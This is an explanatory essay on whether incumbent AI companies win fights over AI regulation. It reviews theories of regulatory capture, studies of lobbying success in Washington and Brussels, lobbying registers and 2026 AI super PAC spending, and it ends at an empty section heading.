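# Do incumbent firms win fights over AI rules?

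## What counts as winning a fight over AI rules

Governments began writing laws specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s. The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024, several US states have passed laws of their own, and the United Kingdom and Australia have debated at length whether to follow. Companies that build, sell or use AI have lobbied in all of these fights by meeting officials, answering public consultations, paying trade bodies to speak for them and giving money to election campaigns. Many observers of this lobbying claim that a concentrated industry always gets the rules it wants, because each company has far more at stake in a rule than any member of the public does.

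The claim that incumbent firms win comes most often from critics of corporate power. In autumn 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant reviewed the technology bills that had reached California's governor, Gavin Newsom. With two exceptions, Merchant found, Newsom had signed the weak ones and vetoed those the industry disliked. In *Silicon Valley's capture of our political institutions is all but complete*, published in his newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, Merchant concluded that the industry's political power had become, for now and even in liberal states, "all but insurmountable". The news site Axios took much the same view of the federal government in *Big Tech vanquishes Washington* (2025).

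Some people who want less regulation also support the claim. Many of them draw on public choice, the branch of economics that treats officials, politicians and lobbyists as people who respond to their own incentives. Its best-known argument about regulation is George Stigler's (1971), that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), applies public choice to AI and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave the technology to general law on fraud, injury and contract. Dickinson writes that the real choice is "between the status quo and whatever Google might wish the law to be". Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also uses public choice to argue against a central government regulator for AI, but worries at least as much about hospitals,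 lawyers, schools and media companies, which could lobby the regulator to slow down a technology that competes with them.

Any test of winning depends on what the companies want, and these writers disagree about that. The advocacy group Tech Oversight, in a newsletter titled *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, says the goal is zero regulation at every level of government. Dickinson expects large companies to seek rules that match what they already do and that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. Ball, from the same school, thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for such rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and most feared weak rules or none. Whether a light federal law counts as a win depends on whether a company wanted no law or one that would hold back its smaller rivals.

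People also sometimes confuse "always" winning with "usually" winning. One clear loss refutes "always", but testing "usually" requires a count of wins and losses over many fights. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) observe in *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* that scholars are much more equivocal on that question than popular accounts.

### Who the incumbents are

An incumbent firm is an established company that already holds a large share of the market a rule would cover. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of industry tactics drawn largely from press reports, lists ten companies as "Big AI": Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The label covers businesses that a given rule would affect in quite different ways.

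Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. A safety law for advanced models affects them first, and legislators usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, sometimes also by revenue. Cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out that computing power. In 2025 Microsoft also had a right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The AI Now Institute argues in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that such companies profit from growing demand for AI whichever developer leads, so a rule that hurts one developer may do them little harm. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell to both developers and cloud companies. Nvidia loses sales when a government restricts chip exports, while a frontier developer may gain if the restriction holds back a foreign rival.

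Trade associations lobby for many companies at once. TechNet's members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies that only use AI, such as insurers, banks and employers, also have a stake, because they would have to comply with rules on automated decisions about customers and staff. *The United States*, a critical account by SOMO, a Dutch centre for research on multinationals, describes how the California Chamber of Commerce brought insurance, advertising and finance companies together with the technology sector in 2025 to oppose AB 1018, a bill that would have required bias tests for systems that make such decisions. If insurers did much to stop that bill, its defeat is a poor measure of Google's power. And if "industry" means all these companies together, the claim that industry wins can hardly be false, because some company wins whenever there are companies on both sides.

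### Where a rule can change

A company can affect a rule long before anyone votes on it. At the agenda stage, legislators or officials decide whether to take up a subject. Then somebody writes a draft, often after asking companies how the technology works, and may put it out for consultation. Dür (2008) points out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a researcher who sees a proposal pass with hardly any lobbying may conclude that interest groups had no effect, when they had already shaped its contents.

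Amendments can matter as much as votes and signatures in deciding who wins a fight over AI rules. SB 1047, a California safety bill for the largest AI models, passed the legislature in 2024 despite fierce opposition from technology investors and companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* attributed the veto to pressure from Silicon Valley. In 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Before the Senate voted, its members had cut the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted money from a $500 million fund, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). These amendments were a partial loss for the ban's supporters, and the Senate then removed the ban entirely. TIME's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level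 AI Regulation* called that outcome a blow to big technology companies.

Delay is a less visible way to win. The legislator who introduced AB 1018 paused it in 2025 to allow more consultation, and Tech Policy Press, in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* (2025), noted that committees had pushed several other bills into the next session. Companies can also win after a law takes effect if it isn't enforced. SOMO, citing the consumer group Public Citizen, reported that the Trump administration had halted or withdrawn a third of federal investigations into alleged misconduct by large technology companies. Finally, companies can challenge AI rules in court. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta in a case the government had filed about five years earlier, though that case was brought under old competition law.

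A US federal agency can write binding rules only under powers that Congress has given it, and it usually does so through a procedure called notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites anyone to comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The proposal, comments and supporting studies go into a public file called the docket. The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain its final choice. A court can strike down a rule that it finds arbitrary, or one so different from the proposal that nobody could have anticipated it. Companies therefore have good reason to reach the agency before it publishes anything, and to put in the docket any arguments they may later want to make in court. Agencies also issue requests for information, which collect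 comments in the same way but need not lead to a rule.

In the EU, only the European Commission, the executive arm, can formally propose most laws. After consulting the public, it sends a draft to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit. Parliament and the Council each work out their own amendments, and negotiators from all three bodies then usually settle a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Both Parliament and the Council must approve the text, Parliament normally by a simple majority and the Council by a qualified majority. For most laws, a qualified majority means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015), the Commission tends to propose a change only where it expects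 enough support to pass it. Most proposals become law, so companies that prefer no regulation spend the process limiting their losses.

### Keeping score

Preference attainment is how close a final text comes to what an actor asked for, measured provision by provision. A simple score is the share of the contested distance that a company wins:

M = (x0 − xf) / (x0 − xi)

Here x0 is the first draft, xf the final text and xi the company's ideal, all placed on one scale. M is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if the company gets exactly what it wants, and negative if the text moves away from the company's ideal.

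The score leaves out how the company would have fared with no law. In an invented example, the scale measures strictness, with no law at 0. A legislator publishes a bill at 10, which requires outside audits before every release and carries heavy fines. The company's ideal is 1, a duty to publish a short statement of its safety practices, which it prefers to no law because customers find the statement reassuring. After a year of lobbying, the legislature passes a text at 4, which requires the company to write and publish its own safety plan and report serious accidents. M is (10 − 4) / (10 − 1), or 67%. But the new law is 3 points from the company's ideal and no law would have been 1 point away, so the company would have done better had the bill died.

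Whether the company won depends on the baseline, meaning the text or state of affairs used to measure the win. Dür and colleagues use the state of affairs without the decision, and on that measure the company lost. But if state laws at 7 already bound the company and the new law replaces them, it gained, because the rules moved from 6 points away from its position to 3.

The first draft is also an awkward baseline because people choose it. A legislator who expects to bargain may open at 16, and the same final text at 4 then gives the company a score of 80%. If the company's experts persuaded the drafters to lower the number to 5 before publication, the score falls to 25%, although the company did more to shape the text.

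California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is a real case of the same difficulty. Legislators rushed the law through to head off a privacy ballot initiative backed by Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, and relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson presents the episode as an example of capture but grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights. The companies won compared with what the initiative would have done, but lost compared with the law as it stood in 2017.

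A score for a whole law also needs a weight for each provision, since a company can win nine small provisions and lose the one it cares about. There is no neutral way to set these weights. Even on single issues, the choice of distance measure affects the findings, as Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall showed by comparing several in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*.

### Agreement is not influence

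An actor has influence when its wishes help cause the outcome. A high M shows only that the text matches what the company wanted. The official may already have held the same view, or somebody else may have caused the change, such as a foreign government, a group of universities or another industry. Dür and colleagues call this kind of success luck and admit that they cannot rule it out in any single case. They add that luck alone would not make one type of actor succeed consistently more often than another.

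In January 2026 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights*, which compares the Commission's "Digital Omnibus" article by article with the positions of large technology companies. The package would loosen EU rules on data and AI. The groups read the matches as signs of the companies' influence. The matches establish what the companies asked for and that the Commission proposed something similar. But the groups also say that the Trump administration and the European far right were helping the companies, so a match cannot show whose pressure influenced the Commission. Stronger evidence would be a company's distinctive wording turning up in a draft, or an official reversing a stated position after a meeting.

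M can also understate a company's influence. Suppose rival groups would have pushed the bill in the example from 10 to 15, but the company's lobbying held it to 12. M is −22%, even though the company had considerable influence.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulation to serve it instead of the public. Wei and colleagues require both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that produced it. A company that persuades legislators to drop an unworkable clause has influenced the law, but this is not capture. Capture is hard to judge because people disagree about what the public interest is. The 17 experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of them did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence. Preference attainment avoids the dispute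 over the public interest, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a win was good or bad for anyone else.

Researchers work from several kinds of record:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying registers | Who hired lobbyists, and on which subjects | Whether the lobbying changed anything |
| Campaign finance filings | Who paid to help or defeat a candidate | How the winner would have voted anyway |
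| Public comments and position papers | What a company asked for, and when | What it asked for in private, or would have settled for |
| Successive versions of a text | What changed, and at which stage | Who caused the change |
| Emails, meeting logs and interviews | The steps from a request to a change | Steps that left no trace |
| Surveys of insiders | Who has a reputation for influence | Whether the reputation is deserved |

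Interviews need particular care because lobbyists have reason to boast about their influence and officials have reason to deny it. Surveys have a similar flaw. Dür reports that on European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's power. Experts can also repeat the common belief being tested, that big companies are powerful.

Lobbying registers can lead to a different mistake, which is treating the amount of lobbying as a measure of influence. In *Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found a steep rise in AI lobbying in Washington after 2022 and wrote that it had effectively throttled federal regulation. But their own counts show AI lobbying flat from 2020 to 2022, and Congress passed no broad AI law in those years either. According to TIME, critics of the ban on state laws pointed out that Congress had passed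 no significant new technology rules in decades. Lobbyists may well have helped to stop bills that would otherwise have passed after 2022, when public interest in AI was far higher, but a count of lobbyists cannot separate their effect from how hard it usually is to pass anything in Congress.

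## Theory and studies of business lobbying in other fields

Decades before anyone lobbied over AI, economists explained why an industry should usually beat the public in politics. Political scientists have since counted wins and losses across many issues, and in most of their counts business did worse than the theory suggests. But each count leaves out some of the settings where business may do best.

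### Why an industry should win

Lobbies have trouble getting their beneficiaries to pay for them. When an industry wins a tariff or a tax exemption, firms that didn't contribute gain as much as those that did, so each firm would like the others to pay. Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups can overcome this problem because one large member may gain enough to fund the whole campaign itself. Suppose a rule would cost five AI developers $100 million each and save 50 million customers $20 each. The customers have twice as much at stake in total, but few of them would spend an evening lobbying to save $20. Any one of the developers could fund a $10 million campaign alone and come out $90 million ahead if it worked.

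Business organises better than other groups. Olson cites a congressional index of lobbying organisations from the late 1940s, in which 825 of 1,247 represented business. But he thought this advantage disappeared on broad questions, because business as a whole has so many firms that each can leave the lobbying costs to others, and because unions and other large organisations oppose it. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still could not stop laws it opposed. Single industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general failed to hold back welfare legislation and progressive taxation.

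On this argument, the few frontier developers should do well on technical points that few others follow, such as how a law counts the computing power used in training. They should do worse on AI and jobs, or on children's use of chatbots, where unions and parents' groups have their own reasons to lobby.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that industries want to use the state's power to coerce people, which no company has. He thought most would rather use it to keep out rivals than to collect cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to US air routes, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. Politicians grant such protection because voters choose between whole packages of policies every few years and have little reason to study any one of them. A legislator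 who refused ten large industries would also face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more willing to help them.

Stigler's main test used the weight limits that US states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. States set lower limits where the average rail haul was short, and so where trucks competed hardest with trains, and higher limits where farmers owned many trucks. These two factors and road quality explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that organised interests shape rules, but weaker evidence that regulation serves the regulated industry, because the limits restricted truckers and served railways and farmers.

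Stigler wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule", and an essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, counts overclaiming as the first of his article's five core weaknesses. But Stigler also wrote in the article that not every large industry can get what it wants, and he listed some of the limits. Public procedures are slow and costly, outsiders get a say, and small firms gain more influence than their market share would give them. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%.

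The theory predicts, and Dickinson also expects, that incumbent AI firms will ask for licensing or expensive testing requirements that new rivals would struggle to meet. The oil quotas also suggest that smaller developers will often win exemptions or easier terms.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put Stigler's argument into equations and concluded that an industry will not get everything it wants even from a friendly regulator. Suppose a regulator sets the price of a product. Higher profits bring support from the industry, and higher prices lose support among consumers. Writing V for the regulator's political support, p for the price and π for the industry's profits, the regulator does best at the price where

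(∂V/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂V/∂p

The left side is the support gained from the industry when the price rises slightly, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. At the profit-maximising price, dπ/dp is zero, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. The regulator will therefore set a price below the one the industry prefers, unless consumers do not react at all.

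Peltzman also argued that when demand rises or costs fall, a regulator has more to distribute and will give part of it to consumers. He therefore expected regulation to lean toward producers in depressions and toward consumers in booms, and governments to be keenest to regulate fast-growing industries. His examples of industries regulated during rapid growth include electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. He called the pattern suggestive and said it still needed a systematic test.

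AI is growing fast and its costs are falling, so Peltzman's model predicts more regulation and a gradual tilt toward the public. The model fits AI only loosely, because Peltzman was explaining price and entry controls, while most AI laws deal with safety, disclosure or discrimination. He also set aside how large each side's share would be, so the model predicts that the industry and the public will split the gains, but not whether the industry will get 55% of them or 95%.

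A rule that protects the public can still help incumbents against smaller rivals. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies can afford to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many small banks out of the market. Similarly, a large AI company could lose a fight over a safety law and still end up with fewer competitors.

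### Counting wins in Washington and Brussels

Journalists and scholars tend to study famous fights, which are a poor sample of lobbying. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues instead drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the pay of social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, followed each issue for about four years, and sorted 2,221 advocates into 214 "sides", grouping those who wanted the same outcome on an issue.

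Baumgartner and colleagues report that 60% of the lobbying campaigns they studied failed to change policy. They compared the sides on each issue by campaign donations, lobbying budgets, staff and other resources. The side with more of a resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on which resource was compared. This was close to chance, even though budgets differed widely. The average corporation in the study spent about $1 million on lobbying and the average citizen group about $178,000. Support from committee chairs or senior department officials was the resource most consistently associated with winning, but the link was weak.

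Baumgartner and colleagues offer two main explanations. First, rich groups often have poor allies, and everyone on a side wins or loses together, so a rich group's money does not get it a better result than its allies. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on phone service and recruited consumer groups to join it, but the campaign failed. Second, rivals respond to each other. In the fight over China's trade status, the opponents had the Democratic vote-counting team in the House working for them, but the supporters had the White House, three former presidents and much of big business, and won.

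This is the best evidence against the idea that money simply buys policy in Washington, but it has limits that matter for AI. The law in force when the study began already reflected decades of lobbying, so a side that kept it in place may have been defending earlier victories. The sample also favours issues that reached Congress and probably undercounts those that agencies settled alone, where studies of public comments have found that business dominates. And money can affect how hard an ally works without changing which side the ally is on. One lobbyist told the researchers that a friendly politician had voted the right way but had not pressed colleagues to do the same, because the politician wanted donations from business, especially high-tech companies.

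The length of the study also matters. The Progressive Policy Institute highlighted the team's finding that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, and many AI laws are less than four years old. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same 98 issues to ask whether the original winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. Their conference abstract does not give the answers.

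In the EU, Dür and colleagues found business doing worse than its opponents. They took 70 proposals that the Commission had made between 2008 and 2010 and interviewed the Commission officials responsible, who identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 organisations with a position on them, 651 of them business interests. The officials placed each organisation on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the "reversion point", meaning what would have happened with no agreement. An organisation's success was

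s = |x − RP| − |x − O|

where x is its ideal, RP the reversion point and O the outcome. On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no new limits, so their ideal and the reversion point were both 0. Environmental groups wanted a strict limit, at 100. The final law landed at about 75. The manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = +75.

Across all issues, citizen groups averaged about +25 points and business actors about −2. Counting any move of more than five points as a win or a loss, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors won and 44% lost. With controls for expertise, number of allies and distance from the Commission's position, the gap between the two averages was still about 20 points.

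The result depends heavily on the baseline. On the median issue, the outcome fell halfway along the scale and was closer to what business wanted than to what citizen groups wanted, so business did better judged by the final text alone. It scores worse on this measure because it usually wanted little or no new regulation and got some. The 36% of business actors whose ideal was no new law could never score above zero. The gap remained when the researchers left out every group with that ideal, so the formula alone doesn't explain it.

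A more serious objection is that business may win before the Commission publishes anything. Dür and colleagues cite earlier work by Heike Klüver, who found that business could be quite successful at changing the Commission's plans early on. They reply that business often flatly opposed the proposals in their sample, which would be odd if it had written them. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't account for proposals that were never published. When the same researchers returned to the subject in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, they listed this objection first. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, makes the milder claim that business is no more influential than other interests.

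In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page reported the most pessimistic findings about the United States. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a policy change. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded which major interest groups were for and against the change, and checked whether the government made it within four years. In a model that included the positions of affluent people, middle-income people and interest groups, going from the least to the most favourable position raised the chance of adoption by 76 percentage points for affluent people, 56 for interest groups and 3 for people with middle incomes. Business groups had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as unions.

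Critics questioned how much one can conclude from these numbers, because affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views count. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, affluent Americans got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. The original model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In a reply posted on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page called some of the critiques sensible and restated their central finding.

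The disagreement is mostly about rich people rather than rich companies. Gilens and Page's finding on interest groups is more relevant to AI lobbying. It seems to conflict with the 50/50 result in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, but both can be true. Gilens and Page counted the groups for and against a change, while Baumgartner's team examined whether the richer side won. The number of groups opposing a change may matter even if their wealth doesn't.

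### When business loses

The issues in all three datasets date from 2010 or earlier and none is about AI, so the overall win rates may not apply to fights over AI rules. The findings on when business did better or worse are more useful.

Business success depends heavily on how much opposition it faces. In the EU data, business averaged about +10 on issues where interest groups mostly agreed and about −9 where they were far apart. At low levels of conflict, Dür and colleagues could not distinguish the success of business from that of citizen groups, and on the 39 issues that no citizen group lobbied on, business averaged about +8. Hojnacki and colleagues reexamined the 98 Washington issues to see how success varied with the type of opponent. Writing about that work for Good Authority, a political science site, they warned that blaming money alone leads reformers to remedies that probably won't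 correct whatever advantage business has.

The effect of public attention is less clear. Political scientists have long argued that business does best when the public isn't following an issue, but in the EU study the number of newspaper reports made no difference to lobbying success. Nearly all the proposals in that study had been mentioned by at least two of five newspapers, so it had few obscure ones for comparison. Press coverage of an AI bill may therefore be a weaker predictor of whether companies win than the presence of active opponents with staff and expertise.

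In the EU data, business trailed citizen groups by more when firms largely agreed (29 points) than when they did not (21 points). Baumgartner and colleagues point to Mark Smith's research on the US Chamber of Commerce for an explanation. The Chamber can take a strong position only on questions that unite its members, such as labour law and health costs, and those questions also draw in unions, consumer groups and party politics. A technology company may find it easier to win a narrow exemption alone than to defeat a whole AI bill alongside other employers.

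Defending existing policy is a large advantage in Washington. Baumgartner and colleagues rank it among the best single predictors of lobbying success, above money. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Companies that want Congress to pass no AI law start with this advantage. Those that want Congress to override state AI laws are asking for a change, so their opponents have the advantage.

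In Brussels, where most proposals become law, defending existing policy helps much less. Of the 125 proposals the Commission introduced in 2008, 108 were complete by the time of the study, and eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. Companies do much better there when the European Parliament has little say. Business averaged about +24 under the consultation procedure, in which Parliament only gives an opinion, and about −3 under the ordinary procedure, in which it shares the power to legislate. The AI Act went through the ordinary procedure. By analogy, a company should prefer arguing with officials over technical details after a law has passed to arguing over the law itself in an elected chamber.

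### Proving capture

A long run of industry wins would not by itself prove regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues require harm to the public interest and industry influence. Carpenter and Moss, who edited the essay collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), also require the accuser to define the public interest and show that the industry intended the move away from it. Under their definition, as Wallach quotes it, this must happen "consistently or repeatedly", so a single weak AI law would not be enough.

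This definition may be too strict to be very useful. In The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach notes that the editors concede in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest. Stigler used that agency as an example of closed entry, but even there the editors found the evidence generally weaker than people assume. A looser standard, though, would let anyone call a rule captured because a company liked it.

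Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, where regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, where it helps on balance but less than it could. They suspect that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. In the invented example of a bill that lobbying cuts from 10 to 4, the capture is at most weak if the public is still better off than with no law.

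The distinction is a problem for Dickinson's case for leaving AI mostly to general law. If weak capture is the usual kind, a law that companies have watered down will often still be worth having. Another ProMarket essay similarly concludes that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling an existing agency. Dickinson's side can answer that a law's benefits must be weighed against its harm to competition, as with the small banks that closed after Dodd-Frank. For an AI law, that means asking how many smaller developers it would drive out and whether the added safety is worth losing them.

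## Lobbying registers, campaign money and reports of influence

There is plenty of public data on how much AI companies spend on politics, but hardly any of it links the spending to a change in a law. US lobbyists and political committees must file regular reports, and lobbyists in Brussels enter their details in an EU register. People who think AI companies always get their way usually point to this spending.

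### What lobbyists have to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, US lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file a report every quarter. They name the client, the lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted. They choose from a list of broad issue areas, such as taxes or trade, and describe the specific subjects in a free-text box. They also give a single total for the quarter's lobbying income or costs.

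Lobbyists do not have to disclose whether the client supported or opposed a bill, which clause it wanted to change, or what happened afterwards. A filing that mentions "artificial intelligence" could come from a developer asking for a safety law, a developer opposing one, or a hospital group that wants the government to pay for AI-read scans. The reported spending covers all of the client's lobbying, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft spent on AI and how much on taxes.

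The Act also leaves out a good deal of political work, including advertising aimed at the public, comments that companies submit to dockets, and lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed most US laws on AI.

The EU's Transparency Register, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission run together, has similar gaps. Organisations describe their aims, list the EU legislation they follow, and estimate their annual lobbying costs and the number of full-time posts involved. Companies give the costs as a range, and nobody routinely audits them. Commissioners and senior officials separately publish a list of their meetings with lobbyists, usually with a few words on the subject. Neither source has a field for the position a lobbyist took. The register also leaves out what companies spend on lobbying national governments.

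### Counting lobbyists in Washington and Brussels

The best-known count of AI lobbyists in Washington is by Tanglis and O'Grady, for Public Citizen. They searched filings to the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms, such as "large language model" and "facial recognition". They found that 3,570 people had lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all 13,699 federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. About 90% of the 3,570 had mentioned AI itself.

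Tanglis and O'Grady show that the number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024 over the same three years. They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, since many lobbyists work for several clients. These pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, and companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the 2025 total. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the tax software company Intuit (51), and Amazon and Adobe (48 each).

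A search like this both overcounts and undercounts AI lobbying. One mention in one quarter is enough to put a lobbyist on the list, so someone who spent nearly all year on tax counts as much as someone who worked only on AI, which may partly explain Intuit's high rank. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" may well have been working on data centres, and the search would miss it. It would also miss companies' use of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's consultations with industry to influence the rules for connecting data centres to the grid.

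The rise is also less dramatic than it looks. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists grew by about 2,200, while the total number of lobbyists grew by only about 1,000. Many of the new AI lobbyists were therefore probably existing lobbyists who had added AI to their other subjects, as one would expect once banks, hospitals and retailers began using it.

The largest AI companies don't dominate the count either. Of the ten companies that Birhane and colleagues call "Big AI", five appear among the top 30 or so clients: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Together they account for 239 of the 6,110 pairings, or 4%. Even if each of the other five had as many lobbyists as Nvidia (28), the share would be only about 6%. These shares understate the companies' presence, since they also belong to the Chamber and other trade associations, and a senior lobbyist with the right contacts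 may have as much influence as ten others. But the quarter of Washington's lobbyists who work on AI represent business in general, including the American Hospital Association and Walmart, each of which had as many AI lobbyists as Nvidia.

In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that digital companies and their associations had declared €151 million a year in lobbying spending in the EU's Transparency Register, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta spent the most, at about €10 million. The two groups also counted 890 full-time lobbying posts, up from 699 and more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The increase came while EU institutions were arguing about how to apply the AI Act and whether to loosen it. But the total covers all of the sector's lobbying, including on competition, privacy and online advertising, so it can't be compared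 directly with Public Citizen's count.

All three organisations campaign for tighter rules on large companies and publish these figures to support that case. Anyone can check the numbers against the registers, so the campaigning is little reason to doubt them. It is a better reason to be careful about what the organisations choose to count and what they conclude from it. Lobbying may rise only because companies face more bills they dislike.

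### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign finance filings are more revealing, because a donor to an election campaign has to take a side. Most of the AI money in the 2026 US elections went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

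The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws. It wants light regulation and one national framework that would override state laws. It pays for advertising mostly through two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Citation Needed's tracker page, *Leading the Future*, describes the network as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, with which it shares a strategist.

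Four people supplied nearly all of the early money of the political committee Leading the Future. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC for the last months of 2025, lists $50.1 million in contributions. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The committee spent $11 million, including $10 million that went to other political committees, and ended the year with $39.3 million.

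The network itself reported a much larger total, telling the news outlet NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Part of the gap may be donations to one affiliate, Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Some of the rest may have been promised but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz put in another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed.

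These donors are not quite the incumbents that critics of "Big Tech" have in mind. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, and the Brockmans gave as individuals. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are not in the 2025 filing. A defeat for Leading the Future is therefore a defeat for some investors and one senior OpenAI executive, and only loosely for the industry.

Its main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has backing from the frontier developer Anthropic. Public First runs a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy. Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,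 separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

It is harder to say who paid for the rest. Citation Needed's *Networks*, a July 2026 tally, showed that Public First's super PACs had spent $20.8 million but raised only $9.2 million from donors. Transfers from the nonprofit, which does not have to disclose its donors, would explain the difference. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who helps run Public First, said that employees of OpenAI and Google had also given to it, according to an article on Ted Lieu's House website. According to the same article, both networks accept some regulation, for example to protect children online. They disagree most over federal preemption of state laws.

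Critics quoted by the tracker suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business. Its donations fit Stigler's prediction that established firms will seek regulation that hurts rivals, but they fit a sincere belief that advanced AI is dangerous equally well.

### How the targeted races ended

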